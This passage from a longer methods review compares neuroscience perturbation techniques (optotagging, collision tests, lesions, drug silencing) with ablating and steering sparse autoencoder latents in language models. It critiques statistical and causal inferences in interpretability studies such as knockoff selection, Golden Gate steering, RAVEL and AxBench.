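Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the smallest Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Estimating the relations between latents requires more sentences than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With $q$ at 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores, since $(1 + 11)/129$ is 0.093 and one more would exceed 0.1.

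The guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the originals well. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so it would not be interchangeable with the original. Enkhbayar claims in the introduction that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, but correctly presents the normal distribution as a stand-in in the abstract. The actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%, and finding out would require a simulation with known associations.

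Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the latents examined are noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow even if the copies are perfect. The method limits false findings among the latents it selects, but it does not limit how many real ones it leaves out. When two latents carry similar information, the classifier may give the weight to only one. When latents overlap heavily, their copies must also resemble them closely, which makes real associations harder to detect. A latent that tracks Arabic script perfectly is not noise, but a test for sentiment should not select it.

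His finding that the selected latents have scores 5.4 times as large as the rest adds little support, because he selected them for having large scores. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret, since he measured it on the sentences used to fit it.

Better knockoff copies could fix the statistics, but the test would still show only whether a latent is associated with the researcher's labels. In a randomly initialized model, a latent that responds to the word "terrible" has a real association with negative reviews. Knockoffs should select it, and the finding would be correct even though the model has learned nothing about sentiment.

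## Perturbation as proof of identity and function in the brain

Refractory checks and knockoffs look for patterns in a system's activity without changing the system. Neuroscientists often also intervene in the brain while they record from it, for two purposes. To find out what kind of neuron a unit is, they make one kind of neuron respond to light and check whether the unit responds too. To find out what a neuron does for the animal, they silence it or make it fire and observe the animal's behaviour. The evidence for identity is usually much stronger, because a claim about identity predicts a response in the cell itself within milliseconds, whereas a claim about function depends on everything that happens between that cell and the animal's movements.

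### Making one cell type respond to light

In optotagging, researchers give one type of neuron the gene for a light-sensitive channel, usually channelrhodopsin-2, which lets positive ions into the cell when blue light strikes it. In mice they often do this by crossing two lines. In one line, only cells that use a particular gene make an enzyme called Cre, and in the other, Cre switches on the channel gene. The researchers then lower a probe into the brain, flash a light nearby, and look for units that fire after each flash with a short, regular delay.

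A short delay does not prove that a neuron has the channel, because a neuron that does have it can excite its neighbours through synapses, and they may fire only a few milliseconds later. Beau, Herzfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning strategy to identify cell types across species*, show such indirect responses in the mouse cerebellum, with delays of 2, 3 and 5 milliseconds. A researcher who accepted every response within 10 milliseconds would have mistaken all of them for direct responses.

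Drugs that block synapses can distinguish a neuron that has its own light-sensitive channel from one that responds to light only through its neighbours. When the inputs are blocked, only the first still responds. One of the laboratories in the study recorded for 20 minutes without light, gave 50 rounds of stimulation, applied the drugs to the surface of the cerebellum, waited another 20 minutes and gave 50 more rounds.

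The drugs have to seep down through the tissue, so a neuron might keep its response only because the drugs never reached it. Beau and colleagues therefore accepted a neuron only if they had other evidence that the drugs were working at the same depth or deeper, such as a neighbouring neuron losing its response to light. They also checked that the spikes evoked by light had the same waveform as the unit's ordinary spikes, because a flash makes many cells fire at once and spike-sorting software can mix up their spikes.

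In one experiment, the researchers had six good candidates for mossy fibres, the axons that bring signals into the cerebellum. All six responded quickly to light. Three lost their response under the drugs, and two were in places where the researchers could not confirm that the drugs had worked, so only one qualified.

Across 188 recordings with 3,652 well-isolated neurons, 97 neurons kept their response under the drugs and 28 lost it. Without the drugs, 22% of these 125 neurons would have entered the library on false evidence. This share may differ elsewhere because it depends on how strongly the tagged cells excite their neighbours. *Cortical Pyramidal and Parvalbumin Cells Exhibit Distinct Spatiotemporal Extracellular Electric Potentials* reports tagging 98 units as parvalbumin cells in freely moving mice because their firing rose reliably during light pulses of 50 to 70 milliseconds. Parvalbumin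 cells inhibit their targets, so they are less likely to make neighbours fire, though inhibiting one neighbour can free another to fire.

Blocking synapses also cannot correct a genetic tagging error, because if the channel appears in two cell types, both respond directly. *An update to Hippocampome.org by integrating single-cell phenotypes with circuit function* warns that many of the genetic switches used for tagging are active in several cell types. Beau and colleagues had this problem with the mouse line they used to tag Golgi cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, and solved it by also requiring each unit to be in the right layer of the cerebellum.

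### From tagged cells to a classifier

Optotagging usually identifies only one or two types at a time and is routine only in mice. Beau and colleagues wanted to use their tagged cells to recognize the same types in recordings made without light. They added 62 Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, which researchers can identify without tagging. A Purkinje cell fires frequent "simple" spikes and, about once a second, a "complex" spike that stops the simple ones for 10 to 50 milliseconds. A sorter usually returns the two kinds of spike as separate units, so the library counts them separately. After the team removed 19 doubtful units, 202 remained, and Beau and colleagues list them by type:

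| Type | Units in the library | Share classified with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purkinje cells, simple spikes | 69 | Over 90% |
| Purkinje cells, complex spikes | 58 | Over 90% |
| Mossy fibres | 30 | Over 90% |
| Molecular layer interneurons | 27 | 74% |
| Golgi cells | 18 | 78% |

The classifier takes a unit's layer, firing pattern and average waveform, and returns a probability for each of the five types. The team trained it on 201 units, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every unit. They counted a prediction as confident if the most likely type was at least twice as probable as the next. Accuracy on confident predictions was above 95%, and 100% for interneurons and Golgi cells. Without the confidence requirement, accuracy was still above 90% for every type.

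For the rarer types, these figures are based on few cells. The 78% of Golgi cells is only 14 cells, and a classifier with a true error rate of 19% would get all 14 right about one time in twenty. The classifier did worse when the team retrained it on all the neurons that had responded to light, including those that had not passed the synaptic test, so using the drugs improved the training labels as well as strengthening the argument for them.

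Beau and colleagues next applied the classifier to recordings from two other laboratories in the collaboration, one working with mice and the other with monkeys. Experts had labelled these neurons, and the classifier's high-confidence labels matched theirs in almost all cases. For Purkinje cells with the characteristic pause, this tests the classifier against ground truth in another species. The test is weaker for the other types, because the experts relied on much the same evidence as the classifier, such as layer, waveform width and regularity of firing. If Golgi cells in monkeys looked different from those in mice, the experts and the classifier could make the same mistake.

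The classifier also has no category for granule cells, the tiny, densely packed neurons of the cerebellum. The team made 82 recordings in mice whose granule cells carried the channel and obtained three usable units. Since the classifier's five probabilities add up to 1, a granule cell in a new recording can only receive a wrong label or fall below the confidence threshold.

The cerebellum is an unusually favourable place for this approach because its few main cell types are arranged in regular layers and are similar across species. In the macaque cortex, *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* found that excitatory neurons tended to have broader waveforms than inhibitory ones, but the two overlapped considerably. The researchers doubt that a classifier trained on mice would work there. New hardware may make it easier to tag neurons directly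 instead. The probes in *Neuropixels Opto* carry 960 recording sites and 28 light emitters in two colours, and researchers have used them to tag two cell types in parallel.

### Testing where a neuron's axon goes

The collision test identifies a neuron by where it sends its signals. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the axon of a unit recorded in the cortex reaches the brainstem. Stimulating the brainstem may make the unit fire, either because a spike travelled backwards along its own axon or because the stimulus excited other cells that connect to it. The delay between stimulus and spike may not be enough to distinguish the two.

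The test uses the fact that two spikes travelling towards each other on one axon cancel out. Each leaves a stretch of refractory membrane behind it, so neither can pass. If the neuron fires by itself just before the stimulus, its natural spike will be on the way down the axon and will block the artificial one coming up. The artificial spike should fail to arrive whenever

$$\Delta < L + R$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between the natural spike and the stimulus, $L$ is the travel time along the axon and $R$ is the axon's refractory period. If $L$ is 5 milliseconds and $R$ is 1 millisecond, a stimulus 4 milliseconds after a natural spike should produce no response, and one 8 milliseconds after should produce the usual response. A neuron driven through synapses could normally respond in both cases, because by the time the input arrived it would have recovered from its own spike.

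The test makes an unusually exact prediction because the researcher measures $L$ from ordinary trials and so knows in advance the interval at which responses should disappear, apart from a small uncertainty about $R$. If responses continue at 4 milliseconds, the axon explanation is wrong, however regular the delay. Even if a neuron passes, an electrical stimulus may have excited an axon that only runs past the electrode on its way elsewhere. A flash of light may start the spike at slightly different times, which blurs the interval. A neuron that never responds may still project to the area, since the stimulus may have missed its axon.

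### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

Identifying a cell does not show what it does. A group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without them. It is sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour while the rest of the brain works normally. A group can have either property without the other. *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, gives an example from the control of rapid eye movements. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump, so either area is sufficient. Permanently destroying one of them causes only a passing deficit, so neither area alone is necessary in the long run. Destroying both causes a lasting deficit, so the pair together is necessary.

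A loss of function can also be nonspecific. If silencing an area impairs performance on a memory task but not on a simple reaction task, the area may store memories, or the animal may be slightly drowsy and the memory task may be harder. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which silencing another area impairs performance on the reaction task but not on the memory task. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because the memory task would have to be harder in one experiment and easier in the other. A double dissociation shows that the two tasks depend on the two areas differently, but it does not show what either area computes.

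### When brief silencing misleads

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that silencing a brain area for a few minutes can mislead researchers about its function, even though the animal has no time to learn a way around the loss. Researchers had long thought that this lack of time made brief silencing a cleaner test than destroying the area. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how an accident led to the discovery. The team had trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, the rats could no longer do it. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed that area completely. Ten days later, without any practice in between,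 the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

To see how this could happen, they studied the zebra finch, whose song circuit is better understood. An area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the songs became disorganized and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. When they permanently destroyed Nif in five others, the birds sang normally as soon as they resumed singing, two days later.

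The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after about 1.3 hours, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. HVC had evidently relied on excitation from Nif, but it could produce the song without that excitation after a period of adjustment.

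Otchy and colleagues call such a role permissive. An area's role is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. They suggest that HVC neurons recovered by becoming more excitable until they fired at their usual rates. In their simulation of this process, songs first became slower and often broke off early, then improved. The real birds' songs changed in the same way, which supports their explanation, although other mechanisms could produce a similar recovery.

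Lesions can also mislead. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* reports that genetically silencing about 70% of the neurons in HVC itself, which is essential for song, ruined the birds' song, but that they sang correctly again after ten days without singing. Recovery without practice therefore does not prove that the damaged area was unimportant. The inference for Nif is still reasonable, because the lesions there removed nearly the whole area, while the remaining 30% of HVC neurons could have preserved the song. In another songbird study, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, the song took 30 to 90 days to return after researchers muted many inhibitory neurons, so the loss would have seemed permanent if testing had stopped after a week.

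The size of an acute effect also depends on the method. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports no change in song accuracy in four birds when researchers used light for 200 milliseconds at a time to disturb the ends of Nif's axons in HVC. This disturbance was far briefer than a dose of muscimol and may have affected fewer connections, so the result is compatible with the muscimol result.

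Reactions to the 2015 study were mostly favourable. Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds, advised researchers to take particular care when using brief manipulations to map unfamiliar circuits. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics (the control of neurons with light), was not surprised by the difference and pointed out that any manipulation may reveal only part of how a dynamic system works. Brief silencing measures how much the brain depends on an area now, while a lesion shows whether the brain can eventually do without it. Researchers need both results to tell a permissive role from an instructive one. Language models can also partly compensate for a removed component, though Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies with the input.

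### Choosing between accounts of motor planning

Perturbation experiments are most informative when researchers start with several explanations and choose a manipulation whose expected result differs between them. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) did this for the activity that holds a movement plan in the mouse brain. In a common version of the task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits a second or two, and then licks left or right. During the wait, neurons in ALM, a frontal area on both sides of the brain, fire in patterns that predict the lick.

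The team silenced ALM on one side with light for part of the wait. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), existing models predicted that activity would continue from where it had stopped and so run late. Instead it caught up with where it would have been without the interruption. At least four accounts of the plan were possible, and they predict different results:

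| Account | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Sides disconnected, then one silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | It runs late or loses the plan | Both run late or lose the plan | Same as when connected |
| Each side needs the other | Both lose the plan | Both lose the plan | Neither had a plan to begin with |
| Both copy an independent area elsewhere | It catches up | Both catch up | It catches up |
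| Either side can hold the plan and correct the other | It catches up | Neither catches up | It does not catch up |

The results matched the last row. The mice performed poorly after the team silenced both sides. After the team cut the fibres between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain a plan, but a silenced side no longer recovered. None of these experiments would have been enough alone. Silencing one side, for example, had little lasting effect, which might have suggested that ALM was unnecessary.

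Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both sides at once and found that the arrangement differed between mice. In some, each side kept its plan when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also erased the plan on the right, and neither side recovered well. The difference depended partly on the task, in which these mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right side tended to lead. Whether one side is necessary for the other therefore depends on the animal and on how it learned the task, and an average over all the mice would hide this.

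The plan also depends on areas outside ALM. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing certain parts of the cerebellum abolished planning activity in ALM for the rest of the wait. This is compatible with the 2016 results, which rule out an outside area that holds the plan independently of ALM but allow for one that exchanges signals with ALM and loses the plan when ALM is silenced.

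### Stimulating neurons in unnatural patterns

Artificial stimulation can produce activity that never occurs in normal behaviour. If 200 neurons each fire ten times a second, independently of one another, they produce about ten spikes in any 5-millisecond period. A flash of light that makes them all fire once together produces 200. If the animal then moves, this burst can cause the movement, but the ordinary ten spikes may not.

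Unnatural activity can also disrupt a behaviour that does not need the stimulated area. Otchy and colleagues used light to stimulate the motor cortex of five rats trained to press a lever. The stimulation was too weak to move a resting animal, but even a 50-millisecond pulse interfered with the lever presses. Trained rats keep this skill after their motor cortex is destroyed.

Researchers use several controls to check what a manipulation did. They shine the same light on animals without the channel, because light warms brain tissue and an animal may see the flash. They inject salt water in place of a drug to measure the effect of the injection itself. They vary the dose, since an effect that appears only at the highest dose may come from drug or heat spreading to other areas. In the finches, a third of the usual dose of muscimol had a similar effect on song. Researchers also deliberately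 target the wrong place. When Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol just above Nif, closer to HVC, the song did not change, so drug injected into Nif was probably not leaking into HVC.

The Nif experiment passed these checks but could still have led to the wrong conclusion about where the song is produced. The controls showed that the drug acted on Nif, but not that the rest of the brain was working normally without Nif. The measurements in HVC were the decisive part of the study because recording in areas that receive signals from the target can reveal whether activity there has been disrupted, although it can't detect disruption in areas the researchers didn't think to check.

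### Lesioning a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can attribute some of these problems to limited tools, because they cannot silence every neuron in turn, restore it exactly and repeat the same behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system in which all of this is possible. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and game consoles. Its design is fully known, so they could compare what neuroscience methods suggested with how the chip really works. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

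Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. By the usual reasoning, a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation, and a researcher might conclude that the first transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

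That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors perform small general operations, such as part of the addition of two numbers. A game fails if it depends on that operation when it starts. Another game might use the same transistor, so the label would not carry over. Each lesion result was correct and perfectly repeatable, but together they did not reveal how the chip is organized, even though the researchers had complete access to it.

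Lesion results from a chip may not carry over to brains. Engineers designed the chip to run exact instructions, whereas brains evolved and learned, tolerate noise and often keep working after damage. Jonas and Kording accept that the two differ greatly. Brain areas may well be more specialized for natural behaviours than transistors are for games, in which case lesions would be more informative in the brain. But researchers would need separate evidence of that specialization, since lesions made the chip's transistors look specialized too.

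A better objection is that the behaviour tested, starting a game, involves many operations, so its failure gives little information about any one of them. If the researchers had tested addition and reading from memory separately, removing part of the adding circuit would have impaired only addition, and the label "adder" would have been right. This objection defends lesions as a way to test a hypothesis, but the researcher must already have guessed that the chip contains an adder.

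Removing one part at a time also misses backups, as with the two eye-movement areas. A transistor whose removal has no effect may matter only when another is missing. Testing every pair on this chip would take about 6.2 million experiments, and testing larger groups would take far more. Li and colleagues avoided such a search by using their accounts of motor planning to choose a few combinations to try. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers studying language models likewise state the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict where and when removing it should have an effect and which quantities should stay the same.

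## Ablating and steering model features

A researcher can change one part of a language model and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged, much as Jonas and Kording did with their simulated microprocessor. The two basic interventions on a latent are ablation, which sets its activity to zero, and steering, which raises its activity or holds it at a chosen value. Ablation roughly corresponds to silencing a neuron, and steering to stimulating one.

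### Editing one latent

The SAE reads the activation vector $x$ at some layer and returns the latents' activities $f_i(x)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, the researcher stores the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. She then replaces the activity of latent $j$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the edited list of activities, adds $e$ back, and lets the model's remaining layers run on the result. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, edited latents by clamping them in this way, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the steps. Everything except latent $j$ cancels, which leaves

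$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ablates the latent, because it subtracts exactly what the latent contributed. A simpler form of steering skips the encoder and adds a fixed vector: $x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$.

In the two-dimensional dictionary with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, an activation vector of $(2, 0.2)$ gives the first latent an activity of 2. The SAE returns $(2, 0)$, so the error $e$ is $(0, 0.2)$. With the error added back, ablating the latent gives $(0, 0.2)$ and clamping it to 10 gives $(10, 0.2)$. A researcher who forgot the error would get $(0, 0)$ from the ablation, which also deletes the 0.2 that is unrelated to the latent. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be lost this way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines steering without the error term, so a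 fair baseline for it is a run on the unedited reconstruction. Keeping the error has a drawback too, because if the SAE captured only part of a property, ablation leaves the rest in $e$.

Ablating or steering a model feature is a far cleaner intervention than any available in a brain. Muscimol, a drug used to silence neurons, spreads through tissue and takes hours to wear off, whereas an edit to an activation vector directly changes only that vector and ends with the run. The same prompt produces the same activations every time, so researchers can compare the edited and unedited runs token by token. They can also read every downstream activation, whereas Otchy and colleagues had to know to record from HVC when they silenced Nif, a region that projects to it in the songbird brain.

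Although the edit changes the activation vector exactly as specified, it also moves the activations along other latents' directions, because these directions are not perpendicular. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that a push of $\alpha$ along one direction also moves the activations by about $\alpha c$ along any direction that has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. For example, a push of 10 also moves the activations by about 5 along a direction with a similarity of 0.5.

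### Strength and dose

The best-known steering experiment used a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 10 times its maximum activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model for 24 hours, which it announced in *Golden Gate Claude*. If a user asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

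Ten times the maximum is a level the latent never reached in the sampled text. The experiment has the same weakness as a flash of light that makes 200 neurons fire at once. It shows that the direction can produce talk of the bridge, but not what the latent's ordinary activity does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the median text on which the latent is active was rated irrelevant to the bridge in Anthropic's own ratings. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific and include other San Francisco landmarks. They reply that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable, but it supports testing the latent at its natural maximum.

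Clamping a latent to a negative value also takes it outside its natural range, because the SAE's ReLU never returns a value below zero. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not to misspelled English prose. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction has something to do with errors. Setting the latent to zero on the faulty code would have been a more natural test, since zero is a sparse latent's usual value. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an intervention of roughly this kind. A model had unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer, and suppressing a highly active Chinese-language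 latent removed the Chinese.

A dose-response curve is more informative than a single strength. Khan and colleagues measured how often a model refused 100 safety-related requests as they raised the push along a latent's direction in eight steps from 0.25 to 20. They define the cost of steering as the smallest push that has a fixed effect:

$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

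where $B$ is the share of requests refused. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 latents reached the threshold, all but one of them at a push of 2, 3 or 5.

Latents with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the size of the push needed was −0.29 in that layer and −0.55 in a layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues suggest that the push also moves the neighbours, which then help to produce refusals. If they are right, part of the effect of steering an easily steered latent may come from the latents around it. Khan and colleagues left measuring off-target effects to later work.

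### Random directions

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 300 latents that Khan and colleagues tested eventually raised refusals by the required 10 points. They had selected latents that were more active on the relevant requests, so this may be a real success. But pushing the model hard enough in any direction might also make it refuse more often. Their controls shuffled the data and left out individual predictors, which tests the correlation with geometry but not this possibility.

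To test whether a steering effect is specific to a latent, a researcher would draw a random direction, scale it to the same length as the steering vector, add it at the same tokens, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. If steering with the latent raises refusals by 12 points and random directions raise them by 10, very little of the effect is specific to the latent. Random directions may be too easy to beat. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, so it may miss everything that later layers respond to. Other latents from the same dictionary make a harder comparison. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of whole SAEs at random values, and one such baseline matched a trained SAE on causal editing.

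A success rate is hard to interpret without a control of this kind. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) steered 300 latents of a small Pythia model on three prompts each. A language model rated whether the steered text was more or less related to the latent's concept than the unsteered text. A score of 3 meant no difference, and 4 or more counted as success. Of the 900 cases, 57 (6.3%) were successes. Because Pythia's output was partly random, some pairs of texts would have counted as successes even without steering, but Jedryszek and Crook did not measure how many.

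When the same researchers added a penalty on the SAE's weights, the success rate rose to 72 of 555, or 13.0%. They had dropped 115 of this second SAE's 300 latents because the automated procedure gave no valid description of them, and they state that the comparison applies only to latents with a valid description. Counting the dropped latents as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

### A two-by-two test

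Suppose that a researcher thinks latent A helps a model recall capital cities and latent B helps it recall currencies. She ablates each in turn and asks the model the same two sets of questions. The numbers here are invented:

| Intervention | Capitals correct | Currencies correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% |
| Ablate latent A | 51% | 88% |
| Ablate latent B | 90% | 47% |
| Remove a random component of equal size | 91% | 89% |

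Ablating A lowers the score on capitals by 41 points and on currencies by 2, while ablating B lowers them by 2 and 43 points, respectively. This is a double dissociation, so a difference in difficulty between the two tasks cannot explain the results. Ablating the random component has almost no effect, so the size of the edit does not explain them either.

The labels could still be wrong. If every question about capitals contains the word "city", latent A might respond to that word rather than to capitals. A researcher could check by rewording the questions and seeing whether the pattern holds. Jonas and Kording's transistors also passed this kind of ablation test, but their apparent link to one game would not have carried over to others.

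Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, came close to showing a complete dissociation between two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both latents seemed to represent green, based on the text that activated them, and both were active when they asked a model the colour of grass. Inhibiting latent B changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting latent A had no effect. When they asked for the hexadecimal code for green, inhibiting A changed the answer to the code for blue. They do not report what inhibiting B did to the code. The dissociation is complete if it had no effect. If it also changed the code, B may have a general role in naming green and A a narrower one.

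They predicted the result for A from its connections to later latents, many of which concern colour codes. They then tested this method on ten groups of similar-looking latents, where only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. A language model ranked the latents in each group, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and an average of 0.5 for random ordering. It scored 0.457 when given only the text that activates each latent, and 0.355 when also given the latents' favoured output tokens and later connections. There were only ten groups and they were deliberately difficult, but the activating text, which is the usual way to describe a latent, was barely better than guessing for identifying the one that changed the answer.

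### Changing one attribute without the others

RAVEL, the causal-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, measures off-target effects directly. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the test to compare five families of interpretability methods on Llama2-7B. A version of distributed alignment search performed best. This method uses labelled examples to learn which part of the activation space carries an attribute. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the test to latents.

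To move Paris to Japan without changing its language, the researcher trains a mask $m$, which has a 1 for each latent to copy from Tokyo and a 0 for each latent to leave alone:

$$f' = (1 - m) \odot f(\text{Paris}) + m \odot f(\text{Tokyo})$$

Here $f(\text{Paris})$ and $f(\text{Tokyo})$ are the latents' activities on the two names, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. One half of the score, Cause, measures whether the country changes, and the other, Isolation, measures whether the other attributes stay the same. Copying every latent should pass Cause and fail Isolation, so it should score about 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

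If one mask changes the country but not the language, and another does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation. But it is a dissociation between groups of latents, so a dictionary that spreads "country" over 40 latents can score well if the mask selects all 40, even when no single latent should be labeled "country". Isolation is also measured only for the attributes on the researcher's list, so an edit could make the model's answers about the Seine worse without affecting the score. Even so, RAVEL tests for a specific change in the model's output, which makes it a more direct test of use than the two SAEBench perturbation tests that failed Chanin's audit.

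### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component, later components may partly make up for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that component A adds 3 points to the model's score for the word "Mary" and a later component B adds 1. With A gone, B adds 2.5. The score falls from 4 to 2.5, a loss of 1.5, although A had been contributing 3:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation}$$

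If B rose to 4 instead, the score would not change. The researcher would be right to say that the model can do without A on this prompt, but wrong to say that it had not been using A.

The finches that lost Nif needed time to recover their song, but a language model compensates within the same run, without learning, because B computes its output from whatever reaches it. The evidence that Hu and colleagues cite concerns attention heads, which move information between tokens, rather than SAE latents. Latents also have other backups. In the chess model, several latents can represent the fact that a white knight is on f3, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The error term also still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture.

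Self-repair therefore makes both small and large ablation effects weaker evidence about whether a latent is necessary. A small effect may hide a large contribution. A large effect shows that the model depended on the latent in that run, but the model might compensate more on another prompt. The ablation might also have produced an unusual activation vector that disrupted the later layers that actually perform the computation.

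Researchers can measure the compensation in a model, which is very hard to do in a brain. To get the direct effect, they record the later components' activities in the normal run and hold them at those values during the ablation. Then they repeat the ablation with the later components free to respond. The difference between the two results is the compensation. In the example, the first measurement gives 3 and the second gives 1.5.

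### Matched latents that never fire

Ablation can also have no effect simply because the latent was already inactive. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for this in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The trained model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal trained a good and a poor TopK SAE on the model's activations. Each had 128 latents, but the good one allowed 4 to be active at a time and the poor one allowed 13.

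For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, presented inputs containing only that feature, and ablated the latent. Bal measured success by ablation specificity, which is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In the good SAE, this was true of 2, and the median specificity was 169.

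The abstract presents the 17 as features that had passed a standard recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. They were only the best available matches, and Bal identifies just one of them as passing. Poor SAEs of this design recovered 11% of the features on average, or two or three of the 22, so the usual test would have rejected most of these matches. Bal later retrained both SAEs with tighter control over numerical randomness. In the poor SAE, 18 features then passed the test, including 3 whose latents never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed, including 2 whose latents never fired. These later figures are the relevant ones for judging the recovery test, and they suggest a smaller problem than the abstract does. The poor SAE also changed so much between runs that neither run's count is a reliable estimate of a general rate.

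The two failures in the good SAE arose because the toy model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the SAE learned a single latent for the line they share. That latent fired on every sample of feature 1 but never for feature 8, which gives it a negative weighted sum that the SAE sets to zero. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted the latent as a nearly perfect match for both features. A rule that kept the sign would have listed feature 8 as missing. SynthSAEBench's direction score also ignores the sign, but its one-to-one matching stops one latent from counting twice, and its firing score would detect the failure.

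A researcher can steer feature 8 very effectively through a latent but could never detect it by monitoring that latent. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other features' outputs changed on average. The steering result is unsurprising, since pushing backwards along the latent's direction is the same as pushing forwards along the feature's. Still, it shows that testing a latent for steering provides little evidence about how well it works for monitoring, and vice versa.

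Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents never fired. With so few matches, the true rate of latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. Before ablating a latent, it makes sense to check whether it fires at all when its concept is present, which takes a single pass through the SAE.

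### AxBench

Reading and steering also come apart in ordinary language models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the automatically generated labels of SAE latents. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

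$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

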